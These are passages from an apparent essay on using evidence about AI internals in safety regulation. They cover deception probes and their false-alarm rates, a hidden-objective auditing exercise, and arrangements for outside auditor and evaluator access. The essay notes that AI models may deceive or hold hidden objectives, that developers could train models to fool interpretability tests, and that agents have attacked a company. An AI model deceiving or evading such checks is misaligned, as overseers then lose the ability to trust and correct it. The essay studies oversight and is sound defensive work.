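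A weakness of the proposal is that the trial accepts only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of test cases. Ordinary tests already measure refusal, the behaviour in this example, fairly well. Nobody has a comparable set of labelled cases for checking that a model has no hidden objective, which is the kind of claim that motivated the paper.

The third test could also reject a real mechanism. If safety training reuses an existing direction for refusal, as reasoning training seems to have done for backtracking in Ward and colleagues' work, that direction won't have emerged during safety training.

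### How far internal evidence can be trusted

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common deception is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of them will also flag 999 honest responses, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. The alarms may be good enough for choosing which responses to examine, but they don't prove that any one response is deceptive.

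In one exercise, teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools and access to the data did much better than a team with neither. This suggests that more access helps, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the data.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence may be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. For example, a probe may reliably read something that the model doesn't use. They reply that agreement between three kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one kind alone. If the trial can't produce reproducible evidence, they want regulators to ask for narrower claims.

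Agreement among the three tests helps only if they can fail separately. A developer could train a model to have a clear refusal direction that passes all three but has little influence in ordinary use. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and want trials to include deliberate attempts to fool the tests.

A second objection is that good behavioural tests, combined with a structured argument for safety, may be enough, as they are in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu agree for narrow claims but reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI systems fail. A related proposal is to limit what a model can do, so that it causes little harm whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu see this as a complement, because it does not show whether the model has a hidden objective.

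Continued monitoring is enough for some decisions. A developer who sees agents attacking another company can stop them without knowing their motives, as *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* also points out. Motives matter when the developer has to decide whether a change in training has removed the cause.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review internal methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They treat these methods as one approach among many, to use alongside behavioural tests. One risk they list is false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding. They also propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, which would make it easier to compare internal evidence from different developers.

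### What outside auditors can obtain

Ordinary customers get a model's text, but they mostly don't get token probabilities for OpenAI's recent reasoning models. Auditors with special agreements can get much more, though the terms vary even for a single organisation.

At OpenAI, METR's investigators could read unedited chains of thought but could quote only thirty passages from them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they examined the company's assessment of its own models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

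METR's agreement to investigate the four Claude incidents is broader. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, it runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. In October 2026, Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

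In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

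It is unclear whether any of these arrangements gives auditors access to activations. An auditor allowed into internal systems would also need to run the model with software that can record and change its internal values. Tools such as transcoders must be trained for each model, which an outside team could hardly do without the developer's help.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to go beyond the initial facts of an incident and ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. To answer the first question, investigators would need developers to keep a working copy of the model after the incident. If developers also kept complete transcripts, auditors could study the activations as well.
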